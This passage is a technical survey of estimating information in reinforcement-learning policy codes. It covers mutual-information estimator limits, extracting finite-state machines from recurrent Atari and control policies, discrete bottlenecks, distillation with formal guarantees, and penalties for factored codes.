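The counts can't fall below k − 1 and k, so the estimate has a ceiling of ψ(n) − ψ(k+1). With 4,096 samples and k = 3, that is 10.2 bits, however much information the code holds. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, studied the error on a Gaussian signal whose true information is known. The error depends on the sample size divided by 2 to the power of the true information in bits. If the sample size and the true information grow while that ratio stays fixed, the random scatter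 in the estimate vanishes but a systematic error remains. At 4,096 samples and 12 bits of true information, the ratio is 1, and even an estimate at the ceiling would be 1.8 bits too low. Their simulations also show large errors when the true information is below the ceiling.

A smaller k reduces bias but increases variance, according to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026). High dimension is a harder problem. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule-of-thumb limit of about 20 dimensions, and many internal states have hundreds. On 500-dimensional data with a true value of 4 bits, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) found that KSG failed while neural estimators came close. One neural variant it tried gave 3.51 ± 0.06 bits, which shows that a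 narrow error bar doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

### Training a network to estimate

MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, trains a network f to score matched pairs above shuffled ones, much as in Bai and colleagues' penalty. It rests on an inequality that holds for any bounded f:

$$I(H;Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f(h,z)]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{f(h,z)}\big].$$

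With exact averages, the right-hand side can only be too low. With samples it can also be too high, because a few rare shuffled pairs with high scores may dominate the second average but be missing from the sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018) describe the worst case in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a network scores every matched sample F and every shuffled sample 0, the estimate is F nats, however large F is. But a shuffled pair with score F and probability 1/N would lower the true bound to about ln N, and N draws miss such a pair at least a quarter of the time. They also found a mistake in the original MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

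InfoNCE trains a network to identify which of N codes belongs to a given state. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information between states and codes, but the bound cannot exceed log N. With a batch of 256, the estimate is therefore at most 8 bits, even if the true value is 80.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) compares such estimators on distributions whose mutual information is known. The errors below are for uniformly quantised data and 10,000 samples, in the same unit as the true value.

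| Estimator | Error at true value 4 | At 7 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.09 | 0.40 | 6.12 |
| MINE | 0.25 | 1.54 | 4.07 |
| InfoNCE | 0.13 | 1.18 | 3.93 |

All three are usable for small amounts of information but poor for large ones, so one term of the bottleneck objective is harder to measure than the other. For a policy with 15 actions, I(Z;A) is at most about 3.9 bits, which is small enough for them to measure. A lower bound on I(Z;A) is safe to report because it guarantees that the code keeps at least that much information about the action. The rate can be much larger, and showing that a code is small requires an upper bound, such as the variational rate.

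### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos proved that the trouble with large values doesn't come from these particular estimators. Suppose a method takes N independent samples and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, lies below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then, if N is at least 50, the number it returns is at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

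with probability at least 0.96, whatever the distribution. For 4,096 samples the limit is 21.6 nats, or about 31 bits. To certify 100 bits the method would need about 90 trillion samples, which a robot making 60 decisions a second would take some 49,000 years to record. Neighbouring steps of an episode aren't independent, so real recordings do worse.

The proof uses the birthday problem. It starts with a distribution that has a long tail of rare values and replaces the tail with about N² equally likely values. N samples rarely include the same rare value twice under either distribution, so the samples look alike. The replacement has an entropy of only about 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a method that avoids overestimating under both distributions can't report more than about 2 ln N.

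The theorem applies to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos suggest writing mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimating each with a fitted model. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it gave realistic estimates of large values in their experiments. The theorem's limit hardly matters for a readable code of a few bits, but it does matter for claims such as "the policy's memory holds at least 200 bits about the game".

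### Two studies of trained agents

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* examines the effect of separating the features of the network that chooses actions (the actor) from those of the network that estimates value (the critic). Its agents played Procgen, a set of 16 video games with 200 training levels each. After separation, the actor's features specialized in what the agent does, and the critic's in how the game changes. Compared with shared features, the actor's held 23% more information about the action taken between two successive steps and 96% less about the next step's features. The critic's held 48% less information about the action and 324% more about the next step's features.

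The researchers estimated all of this with KSG and its extension to discrete variables, with k = 3. In Procgen, they used only 4,096 of the 65,536 steps in each batch, to get the estimates "in a reasonable time". A sample of that size limits estimates to 10.2 bits, which is enough for the training level, which can't carry more than 7.6 bits, and the action, which can't carry more than 3.9. Successive features can share more information than the estimator can measure. The researchers report that other values of k and other distances gave broadly the same results, which supports their comparisons more than their absolute figures.

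By the data-processing inequality, the features can't hold more information about the value or the action than the screen images they come from. The estimates sometimes broke this rule because KSG underestimated the information in the high-dimensional images, and the study capped the ratio of feature information to image information at 100%. Many of its ratios for the action are 100.0% with no spread, which could mean that the features kept all the relevant information or that the image estimate was too low. The same underestimate would inflate ratios below the cap, such as the 90% for value.

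*Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* reduced the code from 256 numbers to 13 with principal component analysis, then used KSG with k = 4 on 5,000 samples from a simulated robot hand. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variation, which may not be the ones that describe the ball, so the reduction can lose information that the estimate should count.

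Repetitive motion could put the basic agent first in the ball-bouncing task through its effect on the neighbour counts. When a motion repeats the same loop, the phase of the loop nearly determines the ball's position, its speed and the agent's code. Samples that are close in one of these are therefore close in the others, which keeps the neighbour counts low and raises the estimate, even though the agent may have learnt little about how balls behave elsewhere.

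Another result in that task can't be right. The study reports that the agents trained to reconstruct their sensor readings had zero information about the ball's state as a whole, but it also finds that every agent's code revealed the time since the last contact. That time is one component of the state, and information about the whole can't be less than information about a part. The zero is most likely an estimation failure, because the state has 14 numbers and the reduced code 13, and 5,000 samples are sparse in a space that large.

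Both studies measured the size of each agent's code on histories from that agent's own behaviour, so the result depends on both what the code keeps and which situations the agent encounters. Running every encoder on the same recorded histories would separate these two effects.

### Usable information and counts

Mutual information counts everything that an unrestricted decoder could extract. Usable information instead fixes a family of decoders, say all linear ones, and measures how many bits the best of them saves in predicting the action. Suppose an internal state holds two random bits and the policy goes left when they agree. The state has 1 bit of information about the action, but a linear decoder that reads the two bits gets none of it. A code that stores whether they agree gives the same decoder the full bit. Processing a state can therefore increase its usable information, whereas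 the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in mutual information. This makes usable information a good fit for explanations, because a code is useful when it makes information already in the state easier to read. It is also easy to measure by training the decoder and scoring it on fresh episodes. However, the result depends on the chosen decoder family, and a low value may only mean that the decoders were too simple.

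One way to measure the size of a discrete code is to count its codewords. The logarithm of the count is an upper bound on the rate, and it needs no estimator. The T-maze code that keeps the cue has four codewords, so its rate is at most 2 bits, and its true rate is 1.47 bits. For a code with several units, the bound is the number of units times the logarithm of the number of levels each unit can take. The count is a better measure than the rate when someone will read every state, because a rare codeword takes as long to understand as a common one.

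Neither the rate nor the count includes the rules that connect codewords to situations and actions. A one-bit code can have an encoder with a million weights. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained policy with a set of if-then rules that each choose an action by a linear formula, and measures complexity by the number of parameters. It also reports the error in imitating the policy's actions and the return when the rules act. A parameter count works well for comparing rule sets of the same kind. When the rule sets are of different kinds, the parameter count depends on the notation: a test on a weighted sum of eight variables has nine parameters and a test on one variable has two, but following a slanted boundary with single-variable tests may take dozens of them.

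### Description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to state the code plus the number needed to correct its errors. In the four-state example, a sender tells a receiver, who can see the internal states, which action the policy took each time. If all four states stay separate, the sender first transmits four action probabilities at 7 bits each, for an accuracy of about 1%, which takes 28 bits. With the pairwise merge, the sender transmits two probabilities and 4 bits assigning states to codewords, which takes 18 bits, but then needs an extra 0.052 bits for every decision. The merge therefore gives a shorter description only up to about 190 decisions. The preferred code depends on how many decisions are described and how precisely the probabilities are written.

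The same accounting applies to sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation vector using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose there are 16,384 units, 20 are active for a typical state, and each value takes 8 bits. Identifying an active unit takes 14 bits, so a state takes 20 × 22 = 440 bits, compared with 4,096 for 512 activations at the same precision. Doubling the number of units adds a bit per active unit, so the description gets shorter only if the number of active units falls to 19 or fewer. A score that only counts active units would miss the extra bits. The 440 bits also exclude the dictionary, which a reader has to learn to understand what the units mean.

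*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) applies description length to explanations of whole networks. The total is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network computes. In ordinary statistics, minimising this total guards against fitting noise. Because the network is available and contains no noise, the paper instead looks for the least complex explanation whose error stays within a limit set by the user. The error must stay within that limit for every component the explanation covers, which is stricter than matching the final output. The length of an explanation for a person depends on what that person already knows. The paper replaces this length with an upper bound computed from the network's structure.

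## Turning a policy's memory into a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is a list of states with a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and observation. If every state also has an action, it is a Moore machine. For a policy with memory, a Moore machine is a discrete code with its own update rule, so it meets the condition that a code predict its own next value. A person can also read the whole machine if it has few states.

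Recurrent networks do something similar with continuous numbers. At each step, the network extracts features from the observation, updates its memory with them, and computes action probabilities from the updated memory. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) suspected that this continuous memory often stores only a few discrete facts. They couldn't train networks with discrete memory to play Atari games well from scratch, so they trained ordinary recurrent policies and then converted them using a method they called quantized bottleneck insertion.

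### The conversion, step by step

1. Let the trained policy act, and record the observation features and the memory at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memory. An autoencoder encodes its input and then reconstructs it. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or +1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the recurrent network, so that it works with the reconstructions instead of the original features and memory.
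4. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.
5. Run the combined network and record each memory code, the observation code that follows it, the next memory code and the action. Each distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine, and the recorded transitions fill its table.
6. Merge equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm, and merge observation codes that always have the same effect.

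Rounding to three levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient training. Koul and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Before rounding, each unit passes through the function

$$\varphi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x).$$

The activation function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x) has a slope of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at zero, so small inputs stay close to zero and the units learn to use the middle level, 0. An ordinary tanh has a slope of 1 there, and its units have trouble learning to output 0.

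No step in this procedure penalises the amount of information in the codes. The autoencoders minimise reconstruction error, and only the fine-tuning loss depends on the policy's actions. The compression comes from rounding and from minimising the state machine, and rounding alone allows a very large number of codes. The Atari policies had 32 memory units, while their memory autoencoders had 64 or 128 three-level units. Even 64 of these units can take 3^64 values, or about 101 bits. The machines are small because the policies visit only a tiny fraction of these values.

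### Policies with a known answer

To test the method, Koul and colleagues built an environment that switches between four hidden modes. The agent earns its reward if it takes the action that matches the mode at every step. In the Amnesia version, the current observation is enough to choose the action. In Blind, the observations carry no information, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the agent has to use the observations and count steps.

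They tried four combinations of autoencoder sizes in each version and recovered the smallest possible machine in 11 of the 12 cases. Amnesia needed 4 states and 4 observation symbols, Blind 10 states and 1 symbol, and Tracker 10 states and 4 symbols. The exception was Tracker with four units in each autoencoder, where the minimised machine had 50 states and a score of 0.98 out of 1. Inserting either of those autoencoders alone gave a perfect score, so the two reconstruction errors had combined to cause the failure. (One entry for Blind gives 5 states before minimisation and 10 after, which must be a misprint, since merging can't add states.)

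They also trained networks on the Tomita grammars, seven rules that accept some strings of 0s and 1s and reject others. With 16 units in the memory autoencoder, the method found the known smallest machine for six of the seven. The exception was grammar 6, which accepts a string if its number of 1s minus its number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough to track this, but the extracted machine had 11, and the network itself was only 99% accurate. With 8 units, the machine extracted for grammar 5 had 115 states and 96% accuracy, although four states are enough.

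A smaller autoencoder can therefore produce a larger machine. Its reconstruction errors send the network into memory codes it wouldn't otherwise visit, and minimisation can't merge these codes if they lead to different actions. A large state count may mean that the policy's memory is complicated or that the conversion was poor. Comparing the machine's decisions with the policy's helps show which.

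### Six Atari games

The Atari games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same screens. To vary the recordings, Koul and colleagues let each policy play for a random number of steps and then replaced 30% of its actions with random ones. The ranges cover four combinations of autoencoder sizes, and a dash means no fine-tuning was needed.

| Game | Network's score | Score after insertion | After fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after | Observation symbols after |
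|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | – | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In one Pong setting, minimisation reduced the machine from 373 states to 3 and kept the score at 21. The memory code's rate can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so its upper limit fell from about 8.5 bits to about 1.6. These limits don't include the encoder that the machine also needs to turn each screen into one of 10 symbols.

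On Breakout, the converted policy scored about half as much as the original. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, but the converted policy never pressed it and the game timed out. The autoencoders had reconstructed this situation badly, and it is too rare to add much to their average loss.

The machines also revealed how some policies played. The Freeway machine has one state, whose action is "up", so the policy always walks forward. A DQN agent that Koul and colleagues list for comparison scored 30.3 in Freeway, so this isn't the best strategy. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so the screen doesn't affect it. It plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, which people watching the policy play would not easily have noticed.

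In Pong, each observation symbol always leads to the same next state, regardless of the current state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy reacts to the screen and needs no memory.

### Why hundreds of states become three

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the minimised machines hard to learn from. In Pong, the screens that led into the same state of a minimised machine had little in common. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered the start of the game, a moment of safety, a close encounter with a ghost and the last few seconds. Minimisation preserves the machine's outputs but doesn't require the merged situations to mean the same thing to a person.

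The Pong machine is the extreme case, with three states that correspond to its three actions, so the code does little more than repeat the policy's output. To understand the policy, a person would need to know what the 10 observation symbols mean, and Koul and colleagues did not interpret them.

Gaps in the table probably account for much of the shrinkage. With 373 states and 372 observation symbols, the Pong table has 138,756 cells, and the recordings fill only those for combinations that occurred. The algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite, by Marvin Paull and Stephen Unger, handles tables with gaps. It can merge two states unless a recorded transition shows that they differ. For example, if the policy moves right at step 12 and again at step 200, after screens that never recur, no observation symbol occurs in both states, so the table may contain nothing to distinguish them.

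If this is correct, the minimised machine matches the original on the recordings but may behave differently in new situations. Danesh and colleagues' results for Lunar Lander, a game with random variation, fit this explanation. Their machine scored 204.9 with 1,389 states, but 147 after minimisation to 19 states. An exactly equivalent machine would have scored the same, apart from chance differences between runs.

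### Keeping the decision points

Danesh and colleagues start from the unminimised machine and simplify how it is drawn. They replace a chain of states that always follow one another with a single arrow, unroll loops the policy goes through only once, and combine arrows between the same two states. They also collapse the stretches at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

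To find out what a decision depends on, they take two observations that lead to different branches and find the units of the observation code that differ. For each such unit they divide the difference among the pixels, using a method called integrated gradients. If f is the unit's value before rounding, the shares satisfy

$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2),$$

so S_i is the part of the difference that pixel i accounts for. Averaging over the units gives a map of the pixels that separate the two branches.

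Danesh and colleagues then test whether each decision matters, using what they call functional pruning. At each decision point, they remove the least-used branch, redirect the machine to the most-used one, and play the game again. If the score stays within a tolerance, they make the removal permanent.

In Pong, one machine with 384 states had a single decision point after simplification. The policy reached it once per rally and chose between three loops of actions. The two screens were almost identical, and the branches followed a slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which alone would suggest a tactical choice. After pruning, a single loop remained, and the machine still scored 21.

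Every decision point in all seven Atari games was unnecessary. A Ms. Pac-Man machine had 34 of them, and removing all of them raised its score from 3,060 to 3,080. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis on policies they trained with R2D2, a different learning algorithm, and again found that no decision points were needed.

Control tasks with random starting positions gave more informative machines. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, pruning reduced a machine from seven states to four and kept the maximum score of 500. The machine pushes the cart left in one state and right in another. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and the switch back depends on both the pole's angle and its velocity. In Acrobot, where a motor has to swing up two linked rods, the machine alternates between two opposite pushes to build momentum. The Lunar Lander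 machine was larger and much harder to interpret. It still had 230 decision points after pruning, although the distance to the ground usually mattered most.

### Two explanations of Pong

Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong policy uses the screen and needs no memory, whereas the pruned Pong machine of Danesh and colleagues needs memory but not the screen. The two groups trained separate networks, so both descriptions could be true, but the recordings can't confirm either one. In a deterministic game the policy sees nearly the same sequence of screens every time it plays, so the step number can be inferred from the screen and vice versa. A policy that watches the ball could therefore produce the same recordings as one that plays a memorised sequence. The taxi's "meter running" and "passenger aboard" components created the same ambiguity.

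The absence of decision points is weak evidence for the same reason. Boxing's machines had none even before pruning. If every game follows the same path and the memory codes rarely repeat, each state has only one recorded successor, whether or not the network reacts to the screen.

Danesh and colleagues knew that in a deterministic game, some fixed sequence of actions always does as well as any policy. They argue that a recurrent network wouldn't necessarily learn one, and that their finding is still informative. Pruning shows that the scores didn't require the screen, but it tests the score rather than the policy's decisions, and they say it may change the agent's behaviour. They compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an even number. Always taking the same route would be just as good, but it would be false to say that the driver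 does so.

Adding random variation to the game would show whether a policy has memorised a sequence of actions, because a memorised sequence fails when the ball moves unexpectedly. When Danesh and colleagues tried stochastic versions of Atari games, the finite-state machines were too large to analyse, and different episodes mostly visited different states. They suggest that either the conversion is inadequate or the policies store many separate action patterns and pick the nearest one.

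### Discrete codes trained with a bottleneck

Quantized bottleneck insertion has no rate term, but a discrete code can have one. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) starts from the variational bottleneck and changes the prior. It compresses environment states, usually images, rather than a policy's memory. Its code must predict the Q-values a trained network assigns to actions, while the method of Abel and colleagues predicts an expert's actions.

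The prior is a hidden Markov model with K clusters. For each action a it has a table T^a of the probabilities of moving between clusters:

$$p(z_t, z_{t+1}|a) = \sum_{k,l} \rho_k\, \mathcal N(z_t|\mu_k,\Sigma_k)\; T^a_{kl}\; \mathcal N(z_{t+1}|\mu_l,\Sigma_l).$$

The mean μ and covariance Σ describe where a cluster's codes lie, and the probability ρ_k is fixed at 1/K. Codes incur a small compression penalty if they fall into clusters and if the current cluster and the action predict the next cluster. After training, each cluster is one discrete state, and the tables form a small model of the environment.

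Biza and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions, including deterministic transitions, every optimal code is a bisimulation, so it merges only states with the same rewards and equivalent successors under every action. Because the prior gives all K clusters equal probability, the lowest possible loss is λ log K whether the code uses three clusters or six, and nothing in the objective favours merging redundant ones. In a grid of 30 rows and 3 columns where only the column affects the reward, three clusters are enough. Their method used all six it had, so the code took up to 2.6 bits when 1.6 would have been enough.

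It needed much less data, though, than an older method that first learns a model of the grid, which barely reduced the 90 states until it had more than 11,000 examples. In a simulated robot task with three objects on a 4 × 4 grid, the smallest bisimulation has 936 states, and the model had 1,000 states available. On average, 91% of the situations in a cluster belonged to the same true group, compared with 67% for a prior that ignored the transitions.

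The experiment closest to policy compression used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Biza and colleagues averaged the Q-network's values over each cluster of situations and used the averages to choose actions.

| Game | Q-network | Average values per cluster | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 14 | 19.1 | 0.7 |
| Freeway | 54 | 36.2 | 0.2 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 20.5 | 3.1 |
| Asterix | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

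In Asterix the clusters lost all the information the policy needed. The gain in Breakout varied widely between episodes. Biza and colleagues suspect that compression made the policy more robust, in which case the clusters describe a policy that plays better than the original.

A single list of clusters grows quickly when the policy tracks several things at once. *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck* (Islam, Zang et al., 2022) introduces RepDIB, which splits the code into G groups and replaces each group with the nearest of L codewords. A Gaussian bottleneck before this step encourages the network to use fewer codewords. With 8 groups of 16 codewords each, the code can distinguish 16^8 situations (about 4.3 billion, or 32 bits), but a reader would have only 128 codewords to learn.

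That saving depends on each group having its own meaning, which Islam and colleagues did not test. They wanted agents that explore better and ignore irrelevant backgrounds. In mazes, agents with this bottleneck visited more of the space than ordinary Q-learning agents. On simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, longer training without rewards helped the agents learn later tasks, but without the bottleneck it could make the same agents worse at them.

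### Guarantees for a distilled policy

A finite model lets engineers use formal verification, in which software computes the probability of an event such as a crash instead of estimating it from test runs. To make this possible for policies in continuous environments with unknown dynamics, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez record a trained policy's behavior and fit a discrete model of the environment together with a new policy that acts on the discrete states (*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, 2021).

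For tasks with a finite list of actions, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s'|z') + \log \bar\pi(a|z) + \log p(r|z,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\, D\big(\phi(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\bar P(\cdot|z)\big).$$

The first part of the objective is the distortion, which measures the error when a decoder reconstructs the next state s′, the action a and the reward r from the code. The second part is the rate, the divergence between the encoder's distribution φ over codewords for the next state and the discrete model's prediction P̄ of the next codeword. As with the predictive prior of Eysenbach and colleagues, a codeword adds little to the rate if the model gave it high probability.

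Training tends to collapse onto a single codeword, because the rate is then zero. Delgrange and colleagues therefore start with no weight on the rate and a large bonus for using many codewords, then gradually raise the weight and remove the bonus. They also replay situations with rarely used codewords more often. In CartPole, training without this replay collapsed to two codewords. Similar replay might have helped with Breakout's fire button, since it gives rare situations more weight than they have in the recordings.

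The guarantee concerns the gap between the real environment and the discrete model when the new policy acts in both. For the discounted probability of reaching some event, the average gap is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount and L_P is the average distance between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next codeword. Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper bound on L_P from recorded steps. To be within 0.01 of that bound with 99.5% confidence, their formula requires about 33,400 steps. The formula assumes independent samples, so the real requirement is probably higher.

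In tests on five standard control tasks, with codes of 9 to 16 bits, the new policies eventually matched the returns of the originals, but the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. With a discount of 0.99, a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8 on the gap between two probabilities, which is uninformative because that gap can't exceed 1. At that loss, the bound is informative only for discounts below about 0.83. The real loss may be much smaller than the estimate. For example, if a transition is a fair coin toss and the model predicts exactly that, the real loss is zero but the estimate is 0.5.

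Even a tight bound would cover only the new policy. The original could still crash in a situation where the two differ, and similar returns don't rule this out.

### Controllers with an exact value

If engineers have a complete model of the task, they can calculate how well an extracted machine performs. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the true state. Their method, Lexpop, trains a recurrent policy, extracts a controller with a finite number of memory nodes, and computes the controller's value. For environment state s, memory node n and observation o, the value solves

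$$V(s,n) = \sum_a \delta(a|n,o)\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s',n'} \eta(n'|n,o)\,T(s'|s,a)\,V(s',n')\Big],$$

where δ gives the action probabilities, η the probabilities of the next node, R the reward and T the environment's transitions. There is one linear equation for each pair of state and node, so 10,000 states and 4 nodes give 40,000 equations. A recurrent network has infinitely many possible memories, so its value generally has to come from simulation.

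These controllers choose the action from the node and the current observation, whereas a Moore machine assigns one action to each state. They therefore usually need fewer nodes than a Moore machine needs states, and the node count is a better measure of memory. In the T-maze, the Moore-style code needs four codewords, two for "forward" and two for the turns. A controller needs two nodes, one for each cue, because the agent can see when it has reached the junction. Its rate is 1 bit, the amount the agent has to remember. A Pong policy that only reacts to the screen would need one node instead of three states.

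Lexpop extracts controllers either with Alergia, an algorithm that infers probabilistic machines from recorded sequences, or with a neural network whose structure can be read as a controller and whose size the user can choose. Hudák and colleagues report that Lexpop beats the best existing solvers on problems with many states. They also train policies for families of environments. After each extraction, they find the environment in which the controller does worst, add that environment to the training set and train again.

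Both extraction methods treat the recurrent network as a black box, so a node needn't correspond to anything in the network's memory. Quantized bottleneck insertion keeps that correspondence because it computes the code from the memory itself. A controller whose value is known exactly is useful to someone who plans to deploy it, but someone using it to explain the network would also have to check that the controller and the network make the same decisions.

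*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) extracts a finite-state machine that represents the task instead of the policy's memory. This reward machine records which stage of the task the agent has reached and the reward it receives there. The method infers the machine from the policy without observing the rewards or the machine's state. It assumes that the policy is optimal, so it wouldn't suit the taxi that turns into a wall.

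## Splitting the code into separate factors

A code split into groups, like that of Islam and colleagues, is easy to learn only if each group has its own meaning. The bottleneck objective doesn't encourage this, because it penalizes bits, and a fact about the agent's situation takes the same number of bits whether one unit of the code holds it or a reader has to combine three units to recover it.

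### Two facts and 24 codes

Suppose a taxi policy tracks whether a passenger is aboard and whether fuel is low. All four combinations are equally common, and the policy takes a different action in each: it cruises for customers, drives to a pump, takes the passenger to the station, or stops for fuel on the way to the station. A sufficient code has to distinguish all four, so the smallest possible rate is 2 bits. At least two codes, each made of two binary units, have this rate.

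| Passenger aboard | Fuel low | Clean code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| no | yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the mixed code, the second unit is 1 when exactly one of the two facts holds, so it is 1 for an empty taxi that needs fuel and for an occupied taxi that doesn't. Both codes are minimal and sufficient to predict every action. But to tell from the mixed code whether fuel is low, a reader has to combine both units.

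The objective has the same value for both codes, because the rate and the prediction depend only on which internal states share a codeword. There are 24 ways to assign the four codewords to the four combinations. In 8 of them each unit stands for one fact, and in the other 16 at least one unit mixes the two. With three facts, each unit stands for one fact in only 48 of the 40,320 assignments.

### Total correlation, orthogonality and sparsity

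Researchers add penalties to the objective to favour clean codes. Total correlation measures how far the units are from being independent of one another:

$$\mathrm{TC}(Z) = \sum_j \mathrm{Ent}(Z_j) - \mathrm{Ent}(Z).$$

Total correlation is zero exactly when the units are independent, and for two units it equals their mutual information. In the taxi example it doesn't distinguish the clean code from the mixed one, because the units are independent in both. It does distinguish them if fuel is low only one time in ten. The clean units then have entropies of 1 and 0.469 bits and a joint entropy of 1.469 bits, so their total correlation is zero. The mixed code has the same joint entropy, but its second unit is on half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit, so its total correlation is 0.531 bits.

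The total correlation penalty favors the wrong code when the facts being encoded are correlated. Suppose the policy tracks "passenger aboard" and "meter running", each true half the time, and the two agree nine times out of ten. A code with one unit for each fact has a total correlation of 0.531 bits. A code with one unit for "passenger aboard" and another for "the two disagree" has a total correlation of zero, so the penalty favors it even though its second unit mixes the two facts.

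The variational loss already contains this penalty. When the prior treats the units as independent, the mismatch between the codes and the prior splits into two parts:

$$D\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = \mathrm{TC}(Z) + \sum_j D\big(p(z_j)\,\|\,r(z_j)\big).$$

A standard Gaussian bottleneck therefore penalizes the total correlation between its units with the same weight λ as the rate, which encourages some independence between them. A designer who wants more independence can give the total correlation its own, larger weight.

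Units are orthogonal in the information-theoretic sense if each pair shares no information, so the penalty is the sum of I(Z_i;Z_j) over all pairs. With more than two units, this condition is weaker than full independence. For example, if two units are independent fair bits and a third is their XOR, every pair is independent, but any two units determine the third and the total correlation is 1 bit.

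A sparsity penalty penalizes active units. When fuel is rarely low, the clean taxi code has 0.6 active units on average and the mixed code has 1, so sparsity also favours the clean code. But a code with three units, for "passenger only", "low fuel only" and "both", has an average of only 0.55. A sparsity penalty can therefore favour a code that lists particular situations over one that represents the two general facts separately. Each penalty relies on an assumption about the policy's factors that may not hold.

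### A mask for each reward

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the agent's rewards to decide what each factor should represent. Their tasks have several sources of reward. In the Atari game Gopher, for example, the farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 0.25, an energy pill 1 and a ghost 5. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each reward and takes the action with the highest total.

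An encoder ψ turns the screen s into a feature map. For each reward i, a mask network outputs a weight for every feature, and the factor Z_i is the feature map multiplied by those weights. Three of the training losses apply to the factors:

$$\min \Big\|\sum_i R_i(Z_i,a) - r\Big\|_2,\qquad \max \sum_i \mathrm{Ent}(S|Z_i),\qquad \min \sum_{i\neq j} I(Z_i;Z_j).$$

The sufficiency loss, on the left, trains small networks R_i to each predict part of the reward r from one factor, so that the parts add up to r. The sparsity loss, in the middle, makes the full screen S hard to reconstruct from any one factor. Because the screen determines the factor, Ent(S|Z_i) equals Ent(S) − Ent(Z_i), where Ent(Z_i) is the factor's rate, so for a fixed set of screens this loss penalizes the rate of each factor. In practice, Lu and colleagues replace this loss with an upper bound based on the size of the mask and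 add a penalty on the sum of the mask weights. The orthogonality loss, on the right, reduces the information that the factors share.

Another loss trains the encoder to ignore irrelevant image content. In an ordinary agent trained with several rewards, a heat map of what influenced the Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward and cannot cause it. Lu and colleagues split each screen into spatial frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They keep the phases and blend the amplitudes with those of a random screen with the score removed. They then train the encoder to produce features with high cosine similarity for the original and altered screens.

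This intervention is less precise than erasing the score. Every amplitude depends on the whole picture, so blending amplitudes changes the whole screen slightly, and the phases still carry much of the scoreboard's outline. The designer also has to know in advance which part of the picture is irrelevant.

The method has two variants:

- In R-Mask, the factors predict the rewards, and the Q-functions that choose the actions still read the full state. The agent knows only the total reward and has to learn how to divide it.
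- In Q-Mask, each Q-function reads only its own factor. The agent knows the separate rewards, so the reward-prediction loss drops out.

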